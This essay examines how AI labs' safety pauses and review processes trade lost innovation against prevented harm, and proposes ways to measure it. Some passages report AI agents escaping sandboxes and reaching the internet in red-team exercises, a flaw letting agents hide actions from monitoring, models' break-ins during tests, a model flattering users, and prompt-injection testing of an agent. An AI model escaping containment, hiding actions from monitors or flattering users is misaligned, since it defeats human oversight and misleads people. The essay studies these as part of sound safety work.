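Faster research makes this even harder. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Suppose a company works at twice last year's speed but loses six weeks entirely. Its remaining 46 weeks produce as much as 92 weeks did at the old speed. Anyone comparing the two years would see output rise by 77% and might conclude that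 the delay had no effect, even though the company produced almost an eighth less than it would have without the delay.

OpenAI's models also kept improving on its internal measurements. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, even though both pauses fell within that period. The company has also published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges they are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

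### Postponed work and lost work

These pauses probably postponed most of the work they affected rather than preventing it. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January and everything else goes as planned, its customers will get the model about six weeks late and lose six weeks of its improvements over the previous one. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued and that Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay, but not all. For example, if six weeks of small experiments shortened a 12-week training run by one week, the model would arrive five weeks late.

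Some of the expense and lost time will continue after the pauses end. OpenAI has to pay for monitoring as long as it keeps its monitors running. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. If a researcher needs an extra half-hour a day to get at her data, she loses about 6% of a 40-hour week. Over a year, that unpublicized loss would add up to roughly half of a six-week pause.

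The delays also had a benefit. Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though he doesn't say this all happened during the delay. The count alone is a poor measure of the benefit, because one flaw that exposed the model weights could matter more than thousands of trivial ones. Amodei considers the number typical of what AI now finds across the industry. Birchtree agrees, and says other companies have found more.

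Anthropic's work on other people's software is easier to count as a benefit to society. The company identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed 629 repairs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Only about one in eight of the vulnerabilities has a confirmed repair, so finding flaws seems to have become much quicker than fixing them.

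OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found ways to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training. It also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, which could have let attackers run their own code. Brotli's developers had removed the underlying cause from the source code in February without realising it was dangerous, but they had not released a new version, which they have now done. This helped people who have never used an OpenAI product, so the 11 days were not a pure loss of innovation.

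In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Too costly, too small or just for show

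Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI brings cures forward, people could die during a delay whom earlier cures would have saved. Amodei also argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that researchers can now learn a great deal from studying current models.

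The same essay supports the complaint that the delays are too small. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is about 12% of one year and 6% of two. He did not claim that six weeks would be enough, and he wants legislation so that other companies slow down too. But a company that loses little because it waits only six weeks can't expect to gain most of the safety it would get from a year.

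Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits the company with sometimes doing the right thing at substantial cost, but he finds other decisions deeply disappointing. He also doubts that operational excellence, such as better security, can solve the hardest problems. If he is right, fixing 18,000 flaws could be worthwhile and still leave the main danger in place.

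Others suspect that the delay is partly for show. One of StanislavKrym's commenters asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The announcement came only 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, and its shares closed up 15.9% that day. A delay already planned for other reasons would cost the company nothing and might still impress customers and regulators.

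This suspicion is hard to disprove, because only Anthropic knows its original schedule. But a natural gap between training runs would not explain why the company moved more than 100 additional people, including team leaders, to safety and security work. Another commenter thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That risk gives Anthropic more reason to be honest about the dates than about how much the delay hurts.

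### Strain among staff

The public departures of 2026 mostly point to too little caution. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough". He blamed their culture as well as their rules. OpenAI also dismissed three researchers it accused of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*.

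These cases are evidence of serious conflict over safety, but not of how most employees feel. Someone who leaves because a company is reckless has a reason to warn the public, while an engineer who leaves because she spent six months waiting for approval can join a competitor without publicly explaining why.

### Slower work and missing ideas

These events show that a leading developer can pause its most advanced training for a week or two and still release new models in the same season. They don't show that it could pause for a year, or that a small company could afford to pause at all. They are also weak evidence on whether oversight stops good ideas, because most of the measures changed when work happened rather than which work the company would allow. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, but OpenAI held it back for more safety work and did not reject it permanently.

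Anthropic's pause in new product features is closer to the problem. If the four engineers with the bill-switching agent had been among the 150 who moved, no reviewer would have considered their idea. They might have taken it up when they returned, or they might have lost interest or found that a rival had released a similar agent. Anthropic's headcount figures would be the same in each case, and they don't show whether the company paused its best product ideas or ones it was about to drop.

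Another measure could affect research ideas more directly. Before using significant algorithmic advances in training, Anthropic now assesses whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make models reason twice as efficiently, but in a form that people can't read. The assessment might rightly stop her or lead her to find a readable version. It might also discourage a colleague with a harmless idea who expects a long argument about monitoring. Pretraining could still begin in January as planned, even if the colleague never proposed the idea.

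## How can one tell whether oversight deters bad ideas or good ones?

Suppose staff at an AI developer propose 200 ideas in the year before a new safety review, 60 good and 140 bad. In the year after, they propose 120. If 56 of those are good and 64 are bad, the review has mostly deterred bad ideas, because staff now hold back 7% of the good ones and 54% of the bad. If 36 are good and 84 are bad, it has deterred 40% of each. The total falls by 40% either way, so someone who only counts proposals can't tell a review that mostly deters bad ideas from one that deters ideas regardless of quality.

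A company can't directly measure whether oversight deters bad ideas or good ones, because nobody knows which ideas are good when they are new. Every available measure uses a substitute, such as an expert's rating or the outcome of a similar project under another reviewer. These substitutes fail in different ways, so it helps to use several.

### Comparing ideas from before and after

The most direct method is to mix the two years' proposals, remove the dates, and ask people outside the review team to rate them. The share of good ideas rises from 30% to 47% in the first case and stays at 30% in the second. The company needs the original proposals, including those that were never carried out, and raters who don't know what the reviewers decided.

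But if raters misjudge one idea in four, they will call 40% of the first year's ideas good and, in the first case, 48% of the second year's. They would measure a difference of 8 points when the real one is 17, and with so few ideas, chance alone would produce a gap of 8 points about one time in seven. Raters may also be biased. The evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment gave lower scores to novel proposals. If a review drives away unusual ideas, raters with the same bias would conclude that quality had improved.

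Instead of relying on ratings, the company can wait a year or two and look at results, such as how many people use each feature and how often it causes trouble. Results are better evidence, but they exist only for ideas that went ahead.

A few ideas often bring most of the benefit, but one year of one company's best results is close to useless for judging whether a review deters good ideas. Suppose 3 of the 60 good ideas are breakthroughs. If the review removes 24 good ideas at random, there is still a 21% chance that all three breakthroughs survive. If it removes only 4, there is a 19% chance that it removes at least one breakthrough. Seeing a pattern takes results from many teams or many years. Counting breakthroughs can also miss an effect on other ideas. The French employment rules discouraged only incremental inventions, so a count of breakthroughs would have shown no effect.

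AI models also improve from one year to the next, so the second year's ideas might look better because the engineers had a better model to build on, whatever effect the review had.

### Starting some teams later than others

A company can allow for such changes by introducing the review to different teams at different times. It might draw lots among 20 teams, start ten in January and the other ten in July, and record every team's proposals throughout. Suppose the January teams' good proposals fall from 30 to 20 by the summer, while the July teams' fall from 30 to 27. Each group probably lost about 3 for reasons other than the review, so the review accounts for a loss of 7 rather than 10. Drawing lots matters because managers would probably choose to start with the teams they trust least.

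The July teams will hear about the review before it reaches them, and they may rush ideas out or give up on them early, much as new phone apps became rarer before the European privacy law took effect. Engineers on the January teams may also pass ideas to friends on the July teams. If they pass on 3 good ideas, the January group loses 3 and the July group gains 3, so the comparison shows a loss of 6 even though the company has lost none.

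A company also can't leave dangerous work unreviewed for six months as an experiment. It could stagger extra requirements only on low-risk projects. The results would help to judge the review of a bill-switching agent, but would be of little use in judging the review of a model that can break into computers.

### What became of the refused ideas

A refused idea sometimes goes ahead elsewhere, as Google's chatbot did in a new form at Character.AI. Scientific journals provide a much larger sample of such cases, because authors usually send a rejected paper elsewhere. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, traced 1,008 papers submitted to three leading medical journals. The three journals rejected 946, and other journals later published 757 of them, according to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014).

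On the whole, the editors chose well. Papers they rejected without review later received fewer citations than papers they sent to reviewers, and papers that reviewers scored poorly received fewer than papers they scored well. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

The three journals accepted only 62 papers. If they had picked 62 at random from the 808 that were eventually published, they would still have missed all 14 of the very best about a third of the time. The figures therefore don't show that the editors were skilled at spotting the very best papers or that they were prejudiced against them.

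Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, reached a more positive conclusion about ecology. Using researchers' answers about more than 10,000 of their published papers, they found that only 3.8% of rejected papers later gained more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Suppose reviewers refuse 100 ideas out of 110, including the 4 best. Only 4% of the refusals were mistakes, but the company has lost all 4 of its best ideas. A developer that wants to look good could truthfully publish the 4% figure and leave out the loss of its best ideas.

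Rejection can also affect how often a paper is later cited. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that papers rejected by *JASSS*, a journal of social simulation, averaged about 14 citations after being published elsewhere, against 34 for the papers it accepted. Some of that gap may reflect good judgment. But Paine and Fox point out that a rejected paper comes out later and misses the attention that a prominent journal attracts, though the reviewers' comments may also have improved it.

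Refused AI features would be harder to trace than papers. Most need the company's own model and users, so nobody else can build quite the same thing, and a rival's version may have different safeguards. A developer would have to keep a description detailed enough for someone to recognise the idea two years later, along with the reasons for refusing it, which should come from the reviewers. A 2015 FDA analysis cited by HMP Global Learning Network (2025) found that when drug companies announced that the FDA had turned them down, they left out 85% of its concerns about safety and effectiveness.

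### Projects that only just passed

The economist Gary Becker suggested a test for discrimination in bank lending that needs no information about refused cases. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers do, the bank has probably held minority applicants to a higher standard by lending only to the exceptionally reliable ones. This "outcome test" has become one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination, according to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024).

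A developer could look for bias against novelty by comparing the incidents caused by approved projects. If the unfamiliar agents that reviewers approve cause fewer incidents than the familiar features, the reviewers may be holding the agents to a stricter standard.

The test can mislead. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this with police searches. Suppose officers search any driver who is at least 10% likely to be carrying something illegal. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50%. This looks like discrimination even though the officers applied the same 10% threshold to everyone, because the test compares average success rates rather than the thresholds for searching.

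The same thing could happen in safety review. Suppose reviewers refuse anything with more than a 5% chance of an incident. Familiar features have a chance of either 1% or 20%, and unfamiliar agents have a chance of either 4% or 20%. The approved agents will cause incidents at four times the rate of the approved features, so the test will suggest that reviewers are more lenient with agents, though they apply the same limit to both.

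Simoiu and colleagues found that the problem produced misleading results in records of 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. Their remedy is a statistical model that estimates the officers' cut-off and the spread of risks together. A developer with a few hundred decisions a year couldn't estimate both very precisely. But it can have reviewers write down each project's estimated risk before they decide, which isn't possible with the police records. If they refuse everything above 5%, the projects to follow are those they put at about 4%.

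Suppose 50 such projects bring 1 unit of benefit each and cause two incidents in total. If each incident does 10 units of harm, the projects bring 50 units of benefit and 20 of harm, and the reviewers could probably approve slightly riskier ones. If each incident does 40 units of harm, the total harm is 80, and the approval threshold is already too lenient.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

When projects are assigned to reviewers at random, differences in how strict the reviewers are work almost like an experiment. *What is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2017) uses this method on 34,215 first patent applications by American start-ups. Within each technical field, the patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners grant far more than others. Start-ups with an examiner at the 75th percentile of leniency were 11.8 percentage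 points more likely to get their patent than those with an examiner at the 25th.

Lenient and strict examiners should receive equally good inventions on average, so later differences between the start-ups come from the examiners' decisions. Farre-Mensa and colleagues estimated that a first patent raised a start-up's employment growth over the next five years by about 55 percentage points. They also estimated that it raised the number of later patents by 57% and the citations per later patent by a third.

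These estimates mostly describe borderline applications, because almost any examiner would make the same decision about a very good invention or a very bad one. This makes the estimates more useful to a developer that is thinking of relaxing its review, since it needs to know about the projects that a slightly more lenient reviewer would let through.

For example, a developer might randomly assign 400 proposals, half to strict reviewers and half to lenient ones. The strict reviewers approve 120 and the lenient reviewers approve 160. A year later, the lenient reviewers' projects have brought 20 more units of benefit and caused 4 more incidents. Each of the 40 extra approvals therefore brought half a unit of benefit on average, and one in ten caused an incident. The strict reviewers were right only if an incident does more than 5 units of harm.

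It matters whose benefit the company counts. A patent helps its owner partly by keeping others out, and Farre-Mensa and colleagues note that a gain to start-ups doesn't prove a gain to society. In *Who Feeds the Trolls?*, Feng and Jaravel (2016) studied companies that buy patents without making anything themselves. These companies tend to buy patents from examiners who grant minor, vaguely worded ones, which are useful for little besides lawsuits. Lenient examiners may have helped some good start-ups get going, but they also left others with legal bills.

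The assignment of patent applications to examiners may be less random than it looks. Righi and Simcoe (2019), in *Patent examiner specialization*, found that examiners specialise even within narrow fields, though less so in computers and software, and that more specialised examiners grant fewer patents. The problem would be worse at an AI developer, which would sensibly send its most alarming projects to its most experienced reviewer. She would then look strict whatever her standards were. The developer could assign projects at random only if they were routine and any of several reviewers could handle them.

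Even perfectly random assignment of examiners in the patent study could not show whether strict examiners deter people from applying, because applicants learn who their examiner is only when the first decision arrives, after they have applied. An AI developer could test for this deterrence by randomly assigning each team a reviewer for six months and telling the team who it is. If teams with strict reviewers then submit fewer good ideas than teams with lenient ones, the difference measures how many good ideas strictness deters. Some teams might hold their ideas until they get a new reviewer, so the developer would also have to check whether they submit the missing ideas once the six months end.

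### Proposals with a known answer

Another way to test reviewers is to send them a proposal whose quality is already known. Investigators at the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, invented a medical device with fake specifications and a doctor with a forged licence (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). They asked three independent ethics boards for permission to test the device on people. One board unanimously approved the proposal after minor edits, calling the device "probably very safe". It did not check the false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device. A member of another board called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and that board and the third asked such thorough questions that the investigators gave up.

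This is striking evidence that boards can reach opposite conclusions about the same document. But GAO tested only three boards, and it had picked ones with little initial paperwork. The investigators also sent only a bad proposal, so a board that refused everything would have passed their test.

An AI developer would need to test its reviewers with safe proposals as well as dangerous ones. It could disguise old projects whose results are known, or write pairs of proposals with the same evidence of safety, one for a familiar kind of feature and one for something new. If reviewers approve the familiar ones more often, they are biased against novelty.

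A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly refuse 4 of 20 safe proposals, the best estimate of their error rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Each fake proposal also takes reviewers' time away from real ones. If reviewers know they are being tested, they may read everything more carefully for a while, which is good for safety but means the test doesn't measure their usual error rate.

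Research ethics boards have existed for decades, but nobody has settled how to measure how well they work. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reported that the responsible agencies had not assessed how well some 2,300 American boards protect people, partly because there were no validated measures. GAO suggested mock proposals, audits by other boards, and surveys. Officials then held several meetings about these options but adopted none.

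### Ideas that nobody submitted

Ratings of proposals, follow-ups and fake proposals all miss ideas that engineers drop before proposing them, so the company has to ask engineers what they dropped.

A developer could keep a confidential register in which staff write a line or two about each idea before deciding whether to submit it, and add a reason if they later drop it. Someone outside the management line would hold the register and have independent experts rate a random sample of the ideas. In the example of the 200 ideas, the register would show directly how many good and bad ones staff dropped before submitting them.

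It is important to record ideas at the start, because a list of only dropped ideas would soon fill up with grievances. People can easily claim afterwards that reviewers deterred a brilliant product, but an entry written at the start is harder to embellish. Some people still won't write anything down because they are busy or fear that a manager or a hostile lawyer will read it. Dangerous research ideas also need special protection, since a list of ways to misuse a model would be a target for theft.

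The company can estimate how many dropped ideas the register misses by comparing it with a second source. Suppose the register contains 40 dropped ideas, separate interviews turn up 30, and 12 appear in both. The register contains 12 of the 30 ideas from the interviews, or 40%, so the total number of dropped ideas is about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. This calculation assumes that an idea's chance of appearing in the interviews doesn't depend on whether it is in the register. In practice, talkative people's ideas will probably appear in both sources and secretive people's in neither, in which case the total is more than 100.

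Surveys cost less. The most useful question may be how likely staff think reviewers are to approve a typical harmless feature. If staff greatly underestimate the approval rate for such features, some are probably dropping ideas because of that mistake. Staff can also be asked directly whether they have dropped an idea because of review, much as developers in the German survey were asked about apps they had held back.

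People may not answer truthfully, even to a neutral researcher. Paine and Fox compared authors' survey answers with the records of five ecology journals. The rejection rates they calculated from the answers were only 58–71% of the true rates, partly because they surveyed only authors whose papers had eventually been published. Similarly, a survey of current staff misses engineers who left because they were fed up with review.

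One survey technique does more to hide each person's answer. Half the staff see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I dropped an idea this year because of review". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of staff have dropped an idea because of review, and no one has had to say whether they did. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way.

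### The harm that did not happen

All these methods are better at finding lost benefits than prevented harms, because a company can see what it missed when a rival releases a feature, but it can't observe a disaster that its reviewers prevented.

Suppose a developer's projects have a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster that would do 10,000 units of harm, and review cuts the chance to 1%. Review then prevents 100 units of expected harm a year, more than all 60 good ideas in the first example would be worth at 1 unit each. Over ten years, the company has a 90% chance of no disaster with review and an 82% chance without it. Since ten years without a disaster is the most likely outcome either way, a critic could later call the review a waste of money.

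Smaller incidents are common enough to count, and a fall in their number is some evidence that large ones have become less likely. But the number also depends on how hard a company looks for them. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only by reviewing its past test runs, and a company that never looked would have reported none. Small incidents also don't always have the same causes as large ones.

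For some refused projects, testers can find out what would have happened. They could run the bill-switching agent on imitation websites that contain hostile instructions. If 1,000 attacks all fail, the true success rate of such attacks is probably below 0.3%, and the refusal starts to look like a mistake. (In general, if n attacks all fail, the success rate is probably below 3/n.) But testers only try what they have thought of. OpenAI, for example, had no test for flattery when it launched the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

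### Weighing lost benefit against prevented harm

Since no measurement will supply the missing harm, the next best thing is to work out how large it would have to be. Let B be the number of bad ideas that a review stops and h the average net harm that each would have done. Let G be the number of good ideas lost, b the average net benefit of each, and C the cost of the review itself, including staff time and delays to ideas that still go ahead. The review is better than nothing if

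B × h > G × b + C.

It breaks even when h = (Gb + C)/B. The table applies this formula to the 200 ideas, counting each good idea as a gain of 1 unit and the review as a loss of 10 units. It assumes that every proposal would go ahead unless staff held it back. The last column adds a third possibility, in which 10 of the 120 remaining ideas are good and 110 are bad.

| | Mostly bad ideas deterred | Both deterred equally | Mostly good ideas deterred |
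|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas lost | 4 | 24 | 50 |
| Bad ideas stopped | 76 | 56 | 30 |
| Break-even harm per bad idea | 0.18 | 0.61 | 2 |
| Net result if each bad idea does 0.1 units of harm | −6 | −28 | −57 |
| If each does 0.5 | 24 | −6 | −45 |
| If each does 1 | 62 | 22 | −30 |
| If each does 20 | 1,506 | 1,086 | 540 |

When a bad idea does very little harm, none of these reviews is worthwhile. When it does 0.5 units of harm, whether a review is worthwhile depends on which ideas it deters, so careful measurement matters most here. When it does 20 units, even a review that drives away five-sixths of the good ideas and barely a fifth of the bad ones is better than no review. But the same company could gain another 966 units by switching to the review in the first column, so it should also compare its review with other reviews, not only with having none.

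Economists have estimated the costs of an existing review system, American patent screening. *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, by Matcham and Schankerman, puts its social costs at $24.7 billion a year, equivalent to 6.3% of private research and development spending, and judges it moderately effective. *Patent screening, innovation, and welfare*, by Schankerman and Schuett, uses a different model and finds it highly imperfect. Assessments differ in tone even for patents, which have decades of detailed records, so nobody should expect a single precise figure for the cost of AI oversight.

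Rare disasters make the calculation much less certain. The worst review in the table breaks even at 2 units of harm per bad idea. Suppose each bad idea does 0.1 units of ordinary harm and also has a tiny chance of causing a disaster that does 100,000 units. The review is worth having if that chance is above roughly 1 in 53,000. To rule out such a chance from experience, the company would have to let about 160,000 bad ideas go ahead and see no disaster. The case for the review therefore depends on someone's estimate of the chance, and a supporter can always choose an estimate high enough to justify the review.

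Reviewers can make this argument less biased by doing the calculation separately for each kind of project, since it is hard to see how a bill-switching agent could cause a disaster worth 100,000 units. They can also write down their estimate of the chance of disaster before they know the verdict. And they should allow for rare extremes on both sides, because a lost idea might have been a cure for a disease or a better way to monitor dangerous models. If they count every unlikely catastrophe but value every lost idea at 1 unit, their assumptions decide the result in advance.

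### What a developer could start recording now

A developer can begin with only some of these methods. Most of the following records would take little time to keep, and together they cover refused, approved and withheld ideas.

| Record | How someone could game it |
|---|---|
| A confidential entry for each idea before its author decides whether to submit it | Managers tell teams to enter only what they will submit, or staff pad the register with trivial ideas |
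| Ratings by outsiders of a random sample of entries | The company chooses friendly raters or rewrites the descriptions |
| The reviewer's estimate of risk before each decision, then the decision, the reasons and the time taken | Reviewers adjust the estimate to fit the decision, or restart the clock by calling a proposal incomplete |
| Results after a year for projects that barely passed, and for refused ideas that appeared elsewhere | Teams fail to report incidents, or blame them on something else |
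| A few disguised test proposals, half of them safe | Someone warns the reviewers, or the tests are too easy |
| An anonymous survey on dropped ideas and the expected chance of approval | Staff exaggerate because they want a looser review, or play down the problem because they don't trust the anonymity |

Review time is probably the riskiest of these measures to turn into a target. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman found that patent examiners scrutinised applications less after promotions that reduced the time they had for each one. If a developer rewarded safety reviewers for speed, its figures for delay would improve, but dangerous projects might pass more easily. A target for refusals would be no better, since reviewers could meet it by refusing harmless projects without influential supporters.

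The records can also be partly checked against one another. If a manager tells her team to keep awkward ideas out of the register, the survey should still show that people are dropping them. If reviewers lower their risk estimates to justify approvals, projects with low estimates will start to cause incidents. It takes more effort to manipulate several records without leaving a mismatch, especially if someone outside the company draws the samples.

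No large AI developer seems to publish how many proposals its reviewers received, changed or refused, how long the decisions took, or how many ideas staff dropped before review. Some may keep such figures privately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do publish safety frameworks, capability test results and accounts of some incidents.

AI developers would have reasons not to publish everything. A list of refused ideas would help competitors, and some entries would help attackers. The drug industry shows that companies are sensitive about publishing refusals even when a government makes them. In 2025 the FDA announced that it would release its rejection letters soon after sending them. Fierce Biotech reported that the agency suspended the practice the following April, after a drug company petitioned against it, and posted 14 more letters in July.

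An outside evaluator could compile totals, which would reveal much less than letters. If Anthropic agreed, METR, which already has access to internal data there, could hold the company's register, have experts rate a sample, and publish only how many good ideas and how many bad ones staff had dropped.

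## Which ways of reviewing lose fewer good ideas?

The simplest way to lose fewer good ideas is to refuse fewer ideas, but that also lets more bad ones through. A change to a review is more useful if it saves good ideas while adding little harm. Researchers have measured several such changes in medicine, finance and academic science, but hardly any at AI developers.

### Deadlines

A deadline protects a good idea from a reviewer who keeps putting off the decision. Under a 1992 law, American drug companies began paying fees that the FDA could spend on more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for acting on their applications.

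*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals then bunched up in the last weeks before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very rough (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA staff also disputed the analysis. Hard cases may take longer and so end up near the deadline, but tired reviewers rushing to finish would produce the same pattern.

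Even if reviewers did rush, the faster system may have been better for patients overall. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. Much of the speed probably came from the extra reviewers, so an AI developer that sets a deadline without hiring more reviewers should expect more rushed reviews and a smaller benefit.

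What happens when a reviewer misses the deadline also matters. If silence means approval, an overloaded reviewer can approve a dangerous model by accident. Passing the decision to someone more senior makes the delay embarrassing but doesn't let anything dangerous go ahead. Approval by default might be fine for a minor change to the bill-switching agent.

### Supervised trials

Reviewers who can only approve or reject ideas will reject some good ones because nobody has the evidence yet. A small trial can supply that evidence. In 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a "regulatory sandbox", in which selected firms test new financial products on a limited number of real customers under the regulator's supervision.

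Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering a sandbox, relative to firms that did not enter, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. The regulator picks promising firms, which could explain some of this. To reduce that problem, the researchers also compared early entrants with firms the regulator accepted later, and the result held.

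Investors may have treated admission as a seal of approval, so more capital doesn't prove that the products were good. The main results also cover funding rather than harm to customers, so they don't show how many harmful products were admitted.

The bill-switching agent would suit such a trial. The company could recruit 500 volunteers, cap each payment and promise to refund any losses. If nobody lost money, the true rate of losses would probably be below 0.6%. That could still mean as many as 6,000 victims among a million users, so the company should expand in stages. A trial like this works because the volunteers bear most of the risk and would soon notice a missing payment. It would not work for a model that might break into other people's computers, because those people would not have agreed to the risk, just as Hugging Face had not volunteered for OpenAI's test.

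### Advice before the work begins

A project is easiest to redesign before much work has been done on it. At Stanford, researchers who apply to certain grant programmes must describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel from different disciplines discusses the statement with them, and they receive no money until they have completed the process.

*Ethics and Society Review*, by the computer scientist Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021), evaluates the first year of a review process used with a large AI grant programme. (This is not the Bernstein of the phone factory study.) All the researchers who answered the survey were willing to submit future projects to the process, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. The review panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, possible misuse and unrepresentative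 data.

Only about two dozen people answered, and all of them had gone through the review, so the survey missed anyone who had avoided the grant programme because of it. Respondents may also have been polite about a panel that could block their next grant. Still, if the review had ruined good projects, at least one respondent would probably not have wanted to go through it again.

Nobody has measured how much harm the panel prevented. A statement written before the work begins can miss what the researchers discover later, so early advice can't replace tests of a finished model. Early advice adds few errors of commission if the later tests stay in place, but more if reviewers relax because a colleague has already looked at the project.

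### Room for early failure

Gustavo Manso, who also worked on the study of independent boards, argued in *Motivating Innovation* (2011) that ordinary performance pay discourages people from trying new methods, because these often fail at first and look bad when pay depends on each year's results. He concluded that a company that wants exploration should tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay well for long-term success.

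Suppose an engineer can work either on familiar features, which have a 50% chance of succeeding each year, or on an unfamiliar agent, which has a 30% chance of working in the first year. If the agent works, its successors work 90% of the time. If it fails, she returns to familiar features. The table shows her expected earnings over two years.

| What the company pays | Familiar features | Unfamiliar agent |
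|---|---|---|
| 10 units for each success | 10 | 9.2 |
| The same, but a failed first year ends her job | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| 10 units for success in the second year only | 5 | 6.2 |

Only the last arrangement leads her to try the agent. The company also gains in the end, because by the third year the agent has brought more successes on average.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied American life scientists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports people for several years at a time, lets them change direction and usually gives them a second chance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants fund specific projects and are harder to renew after a failure. Compared with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, the Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They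 also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment.

The institute chose its scientists and supported them generously, so its tolerance of failure may explain only part of the difference. But its scientists had both more hits and more flops, as Manso's argument predicts, and it is less clear that extra money alone would produce more flops.

A failed AI project can produce an agent that hacks into another company, whereas a failure in biology usually results in a paper that few people read. An AI developer should therefore tolerate projects that attract no users or that reviewers refuse, but stay strict about containment. It could, for example, promise that a refusal on safety grounds won't count against an engineer's promotion. Because this would also protect engineers who make reckless proposals, the promise should cover only people who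 described the dangers honestly.

### Willingness to speak up

Reviewers can be precise only if people tell them what might go wrong. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, calls a team psychologically safe if its members believe they can admit a mistake or ask an awkward question without being punished or embarrassed.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She had expected better-run teams to have lower error rates, but their recorded rates were higher. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then studied how the units worked and found that staff talked more openly about mistakes in the units with high rates. The better-run teams were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more.

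If one AI team makes 10 mistakes and reports 8, and another makes 20 and reports 4, a manager who ranks teams by reported incidents will praise the second team and send extra reviewers to the first. The next year, the first team will report less. It will also have a harder time getting good ideas approved, because reviewers who can't trust teams' reports have to demand more evidence from everyone.

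Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that those whose members felt safer speaking up did more to learn from their work and performed better. This is a correlation, and people may feel safe because their team is already doing well. Still, of the changes discussed here, making it safe to speak up seems to add the fewest errors of commission, because candour helps reviewers find bad ideas as well as good ones. It would add many only if managers took it to mean that nobody has to answer for ignoring a known danger.

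### Thresholds, tiers and appeals

Written thresholds help engineers with harmless ideas, because vague standards can make people stay well inside the real limit. But a written threshold can still be vague in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An engineer planning a project can't settle such a question if experts with access to internal data can't.

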